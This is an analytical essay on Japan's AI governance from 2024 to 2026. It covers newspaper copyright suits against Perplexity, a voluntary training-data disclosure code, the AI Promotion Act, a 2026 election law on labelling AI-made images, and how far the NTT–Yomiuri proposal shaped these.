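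On 7 August 2025 three Yomiuri companies sued Perplexity, an American startup whose "answer engine" searches the web and summarises what it finds. They accused it of taking 119,467 articles without permission between February and June, and sought about ¥2.17 billion ($1.47 million by the newspaper's own conversion, which should read $14.7 million). The Yomiuri based its claim on ¥16,500 per article, according to The Star's *Yomiuri sues US AI startup over use of articles* (2025), a reprint of the paper's own report. That comes to ¥1.97 billion, which leaves about ¥0.2 billion for everything else, including lost advertising. The Yomiuri argued that free riding on its reporting "could undermine the foundations of democracy", an argument similar to the one it made in the joint proposal.

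Perplexity apologised for "the misunderstanding this has caused in Japan" and promised to study the claims. The company disputes them, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026). The Asahi and Nikkei newspapers filed a similar suit later in August 2025, seeking ¥2.2 billion each. They also accused Perplexity of ignoring robots.txt and attributing false information to them. Hogan Lovells' *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* lists that case as ongoing.

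The Yomiuri objects both to Perplexity's copying and to the answers it sends to users. The newspaper could win its lawsuit on the answers without the court narrowing the copyright exception for AI training.

The government chose soft law. It consulted on the draft code in the winter of 2025–26 and adopted it on 25 August 2026. The code has three principles. AI companies should publish an outline of their models, training data and copyright safeguards. They should tell rights holders who are taking or preparing legal action whether particular web addresses were in the training data. They should give similar answers to users who notice that an AI output closely resembles someone else's work. A company can decline to follow a principle if it explains why, and the government does not review the explanation.

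春夏冬 (2026) reported in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* that five companies filed on the first day, 26 October. Google published the general outline but declined to answer questions about individual web addresses. It argued that a model is not a database of its training material, that it had no reliable way to confirm whether it had used a given address, and that disclosure could reveal trade secrets. The Japanese company ABEJA also declined, because it had not kept the addresses. SB Intuitions, another Japanese developer, agreed to answer within what it considers a reasonable range.

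The code does cover foreign companies that serve Japan, which the sponsors had wanted future rules to take into account. But a newspaper that suspects Google of using its articles still can't force Google to say whether it did, so the code falls well short of protection that owners can enforce. Amber V (2026), in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*, reports that Japanese internet users questioned whether large foreign companies would comply without penalties. Stronger remedies may follow, because the government's 2026 intellectual property plan includes work on civil remedies and collective enforcement, according to Sekiguchi (2026), in *Japan’s 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy*.

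Publishers are also working on their own rules and technology, as the joint proposal recommended. In October 2026 the newspaper association became a supporting member of SPUR, an international coalition developing shared licensing standards and tools to track how AI companies use news (Ayohata, 2026, *生成AI対策の連合体に朝日新聞が参加*).

### What the sponsors stood to gain

An obvious objection to the joint proposal is that its sponsors would have profited from much of it. Stronger copyright would help the Yomiuri charge for its articles. Originator Profile would make established publishers easier to recognise, and both companies belonged to the group developing it. A market with many AIs of equal standing would benefit NTT, whose small Japanese model competes with much larger American ones. In B2B2X arrangements, NTT would also often be the first business, supplying other businesses that serve the end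 users, and those businesses would absorb the risk.

In a Wall Street Journal report published in To Vima, NTT's spokesman said the company worked with American technology giants and saw valuable uses for generative AI. He said NTT believed the technology carried particular risks when people used it maliciously to manipulate public opinion. This makes it less likely that NTT was simply trying to keep foreign rivals out, but it leaves open whether NTT would benefit from the rules it proposed.

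A better defence is that the sponsors' interests conflicted. NTT trains language models and benefits from the 2018 copyright exception, while the Yomiuri wants more control over its articles. Their demand for enforceable copyright protection without excessive restriction looks like a compromise between the two. Their most forceful demand was for zoning, which would restrict AI in elections and security. Neither company had much to gain commercially from this, so self-interest explains it much less well than it explains the copyright and technology proposals.

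NTT's own conduct is harder to reconcile with the joint proposal. NTT disclosed in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it did not publish information about its training data. It also left the labelling of AI-written text to its agreements with users, because labels might affect the user experience, although it had warned a year earlier that AI text easily fools people. NTT was not among the five companies that filed under the government's code on the first day, though it could still file later.

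## From the proposal to Japan's AI and election laws, 2024 to 2026

On 11 April, three days after NTT and the Yomiuri published their proposal, the ruling LDP (自民党) announced a rather different goal. Its AI project team wanted Japan to become "the world's most AI-friendly country", meaning the easiest place to develop and use AI. The team's white paper, 自民党's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), proposed that companies manage most risks themselves by following guidelines. The law would impose only the minimum necessary duties, and only for models that posed extremely large risks.

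Both documents combined a lot of soft law with a little hard law, but they applied the hard law differently. NTT and the Yomiuri wanted zoning by field, whereas the LDP team wanted to regulate models according to how dangerous they were, which would exempt a chatbot with limited capabilities even in an election campaign. For elections, the team suggested only that companies repeat in Japan a voluntary pledge to combat deceptive uses of AI, which 20 global firms had made in Munich that February.

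### From binding duties to voluntary effort

Officials were still considering binding rules that May. In *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), a paper on how Japan might regulate AI, the government's AI Strategy Team sorted companies by role and by how much harm their AI could do. It wanted no new regulation for low-risk developers, many of which were startups. For medicine and self-driving cars, it said ministries could rely on existing safety law.

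The team left open how to regulate developers of large general-purpose models, but thought a law might be needed to back up the guidelines. It had in mind co-regulation, which the sponsors had also recommended, with legal duties to manage risk and share information. It also suggested considering a duty to disclose deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of people or events), an idea it credited to the EU's AI bill.

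In July 2024 the government set up a study group to decide whether Japan needed an AI law. The group held hearings with 15 companies, experts and other bodies. On 4 February 2025 it published an interim report with the AI Strategy Council, *中間とりまとめ* (2025). The report included a KPMG survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. Only 13 percent of the Japanese respondents thought that current rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed. But 77 percent thought AI needed regulation, which put Japan near the middle.

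The council and study group nevertheless wanted to reserve legal regulation for problems that businesses could not be expected to solve voluntarily. They gave several reasons:

- Japanese companies are careful to obey the law, so they might respond to a new rule by holding back more research and products than it required.
- Guidelines can change as quickly as the technology, whereas a law with penalties has to define precisely what it forbids, which takes time.
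- Japan was already behind. Only 9.1 percent of individuals there used generative AI, against 46.3 percent in the United States and 56.3 percent in China.
- A statutory duty can influence companies, including foreign ones, even without a penalty.

The first reason is the weakest when it comes to elections. Foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, as the interim report acknowledged, and they may not share this caution. Fake videos of candidates may also be made by individuals rather than companies.

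In a table of AI risks, the council and study group listed false information about a candidate next to the laws that already applied to it, including criminal defamation and the Public Offices Election Act. The only risk they listed without a law was humans losing control of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people. So they saw no obvious gap in election law, the area where the sponsors had most wanted new legislation. They left the use of AI in national security to the security ministries.

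### What the AI Promotion Act requires

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in the spring of 2025. Its English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), runs to 28 articles, mostly about what the government should do. It creates a headquarters of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister and has them draw up a national plan. Three articles matter most for companies:

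- **Article 7** asks businesses to try to use AI actively and requires them to cooperate with government measures.
- **Article 13** has the government issue guidelines in line with international norms, which it did in December 2025.
- **Article 16** has the government study cases in which the misuse of AI has violated people's rights, then give guidance and advice.

If a company's image generator kept producing realistic fakes of Japanese politicians, officials could investigate under Article 16 and advise the company to block such requests. Article 7 would oblige the company to cooperate, but officials could not fine it under the Act if it ignored them. Someone using the generator at home would have even weaker obligations, since under Article 8 citizens are only expected to try to understand AI and to cooperate with the government.

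The Act contains no rules on elections. It treats AI's importance to national security as a reason to develop more of it, which is almost the opposite of the joint proposal's position. On 23 December 2025 the cabinet adopted the first national plan under the Act, the Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025). The plan directs the defence ministry to promote AI to strengthen the country's defences. It again aims to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world, though it lists disinformation and cyberattacks among the risks.

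In a non-binding resolution attached to the bill on 27 May 2025, before the Act passed, the upper house's cabinet committee asked the government to look for effective measures against companies that ignored its advice. It also asked the government to consider regulation that became stricter as the risk increased, if new risks emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. The committee warned against placing excessive burdens on companies.

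### The argument over penalties

The Yomiuri had criticised the bill on the same grounds in its March 2025 editorial in The Japan News, doubting that AI developers would follow guidance that nobody could enforce. Some LDP members had wanted penalties for unscrupulous developers, but the government had refused. The Yomiuri asked parliament to consider strengthening the bill.

By October The Yomiuri Shimbun was calling for "firm legal regulations". Its *Aren't AI risks being downplayed too much?* (2025) complained that the outline of the national plan offered few concrete measures against AI's risks, such as fraudulent investment advertisements with faked celebrities and sexual images made from photographs of children.

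In both editorials the Yomiuri blamed much of the trouble on the 2018 copyright exception for AI training. This is unconvincing, because narrowing the exception might help publishers but would not stop a fraudster from using a model that a foreign company had trained abroad. The Yomiuri did not mention elections or its own joint proposal in either editorial, though mentioning them would have helped its case for binding law.

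The Yomiuri moved much closer to the government's position that December, when it published its own proposals on generative AI. An editorial about them, The Japan News' *Generative AI Proposals* (2025), called for high ethical standards but also for Japan to take the lead in developing AI and spreading its use.

In April 2026 a panel of the ruling LDP asked the government to study penalties for businesses that ignored government requests for information under the AI Promotion Act, according to Asia Today's *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy* (2026). The panel was worried about deepfakes and foreign AI services that produced imitations of anime and manga characters. It wanted the companies to explain their safeguards and how they handled training data.

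In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, published in July 2026, the Japanese government promised to keep reviewing the Act and to use Article 16 more quickly. It said that AI agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, had made the risks more serious, especially that of cyberattacks. The government now intends to amend the Act to introduce penalties, as *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reports. Japan is therefore moving towards the binding law that the Yomiuri wanted, but mainly because of copyright and cyberattacks.

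### The election law of July 2026

Parliament addressed elections in a separate bill. The governing and opposition parties agreed on it on 23 June 2026, the lower house approved it three days later, and the upper house passed it into law on 13 July. It amends the Public Offices Election Act and the law on large online platforms. The changes take effect on 1 March 2027, in time for local elections across the country that April, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bills to Fight Election Misinformation* (2026).

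The main new rule requires anyone who distributes election material online, whether a party or a private citizen, to label images and video made or altered with AI. This scope closes the gap left by the business guidelines. The rule covers material that supports a candidate and, from the official start of the campaign until polling day, material that opposes one. MIC's outline of the law lists exceptions for minor alterations and for pictures that nobody would mistake for real footage.

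A volunteer who posts an AI-made video of a huge crowd cheering for a candidate would therefore have to label it. A cartoon of the same crowd would need no label, and neither would a real photograph whose lighting had been slightly improved. AI-written text needs no label either, so the law does not cover the persuasive chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. It is less clear whether a cloned voice over genuine footage needs a label, because the law refers to images and video but not to sound. One of the complaints in the 2025 election was about such a voice.

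The law also tells internet users not to harm the fairness of an election by publishing falsehoods or distorted facts about candidates, whether or not they use AI. But this rule would probably not have covered the edited video of Prime Minister Ishiba threatening a newscaster, because he sat in the lower house and was not a candidate in that election.

Large platforms must take "necessary measures" to reduce the harm that illegal, false or distorted information does to elections. The minister will issue guidelines on these measures, and the platforms must report annually on what they have done. The law leaves them some choice about how to reduce the harm, so Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan tightens social media rules for elections* (2026) overstates it by saying that it forbids platforms to spread false information. Platforms still have a reason to act on unlabelled fakes, because a post that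 breaks the labelling rule counts as illegal information.

Parliament attached no penalties to these duties. Officials said they had to balance fair elections against free speech. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the Nikkei newspaper suggested that Japan may also have wanted to avoid the kind of dispute the EU has had with Washington over fines under the Digital Services Act.

The council and study group argue that a duty can work without a penalty. This is plausible for political parties and large platforms, which have reputations to protect, but much less so for an anonymous account created to smear a candidate. The person behind such an account does not intend to add a label, and this law sets no fine for leaving it out. Older offences such as defamation still apply, but someone has to identify the culprit first, and the election may be over by then.

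The table compares the sponsors' main demands with the position at the end of 2026.

| Demand in April 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hard law on generative AI in elections | Binding duties on labels and platforms from March 2027, without penalties |
| Hard law on generative AI in security | No general limits; the government promotes AI in defence |
| Soft law and co-regulation until parliament acts | Guidelines for business in 2024 and under the AI Promotion Act in 2025 |
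| A strategy to both control and promote AI | A national plan since 2025, mostly about promotion |
| Copyright protection that owners can enforce | A voluntary code; the 2018 exception remains |
| Wider use of Originator Profile | Official recognition as an example, but no requirement to use it |

### Whether the proposal had any influence

NTT and the Yomiuri Shimbun got part of what they wanted on elections, but it is hard to show that they caused it. The best evidence of their influence is that the May 2024 paper, written within weeks of their joint proposal, recommended co-regulation and agile governance. The paper also listed disinformation that could shake democracy as a concern, under the heading of security and crime.

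However, the shared vocabulary proves little. The government had begun the research for that paper in November 2023, five months before the joint proposal came out. The AI Strategy Team attributed the case for agile governance to businesses and academics in general, and illustrated co-regulation with European product standards. It also used the word *bōsō* ("out of control") for AI that disobeys or attacks people, while the sponsors meant something else by it. If the team had been working from the joint proposal, it would probably also have included the attention economy, the sponsors' most distinctive idea.

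The LDP's influence on the government is easier to trace. In February 2024 four lawyers and a law professor presented the LDP's project team with a draft for a basic law on responsible AI, and the LDP white paper asked the government to build on it. One of the lawyers, Keiji Tonomura, and the professor, Naoto Ikegai, then joined the government's study group. Another of the lawyers, Atsushi Okada, sat on the AI Strategy Council. These three had a direct part in the process that produced the Act, though it was softer than their draft.

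NTT also had good access. It spoke to the LDP team about developing AI models in November 2023, and its chief cybersecurity strategist, Mihoko Matsubara, was a member of the study group. The group also heard from NTT on 12 September 2024, the same day as Google, Microsoft and Meta. The Yomiuri was not among the 15 invited. Neither the May 2024 paper nor the interim report mentions the joint proposal, and the interim report does not record what NTT told the group.

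Official reports often omit the sources of their ideas, so the lack of a mention does not rule out influence. NTT's slides from the hearing, or a reference to the joint proposal in a parliamentary debate, would be better evidence for or against it. But if NTT did use its access to argue for hard law on elections, it did not persuade the study group.

In a footnote to the interim report, the council and study group gave Originator Profile and C2PA as examples of technology that shows where content came from. This was a small success for Originator Profile's backers, but they had been promoting the technology since 2022 and may not have needed the joint proposal to bring it to the government's attention.

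The 2026 election law has more obvious causes. On 28 January 2026, the day after the general election campaign officially began, people were sharing an AI-made video of a speech that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi never gave, according to J-CAST's *選挙での中傷動画根絶は出来るか* (2026). People had also complained about AI smears in the ruling LDP's 2025 leadership contest, which gave the party a direct interest in the problem. In the reasons attached to the bill, its sponsors cited only how people were using the internet in elections.

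The contents of the law also seem to have come from a source other than the proposal. NTT and the Yomiuri never asked for labels on AI-made images, or for a duty on platforms to protect elections. The EU had adopted both kinds of rule by the summer of 2024, and Japanese officials had been studying them since at least that spring.
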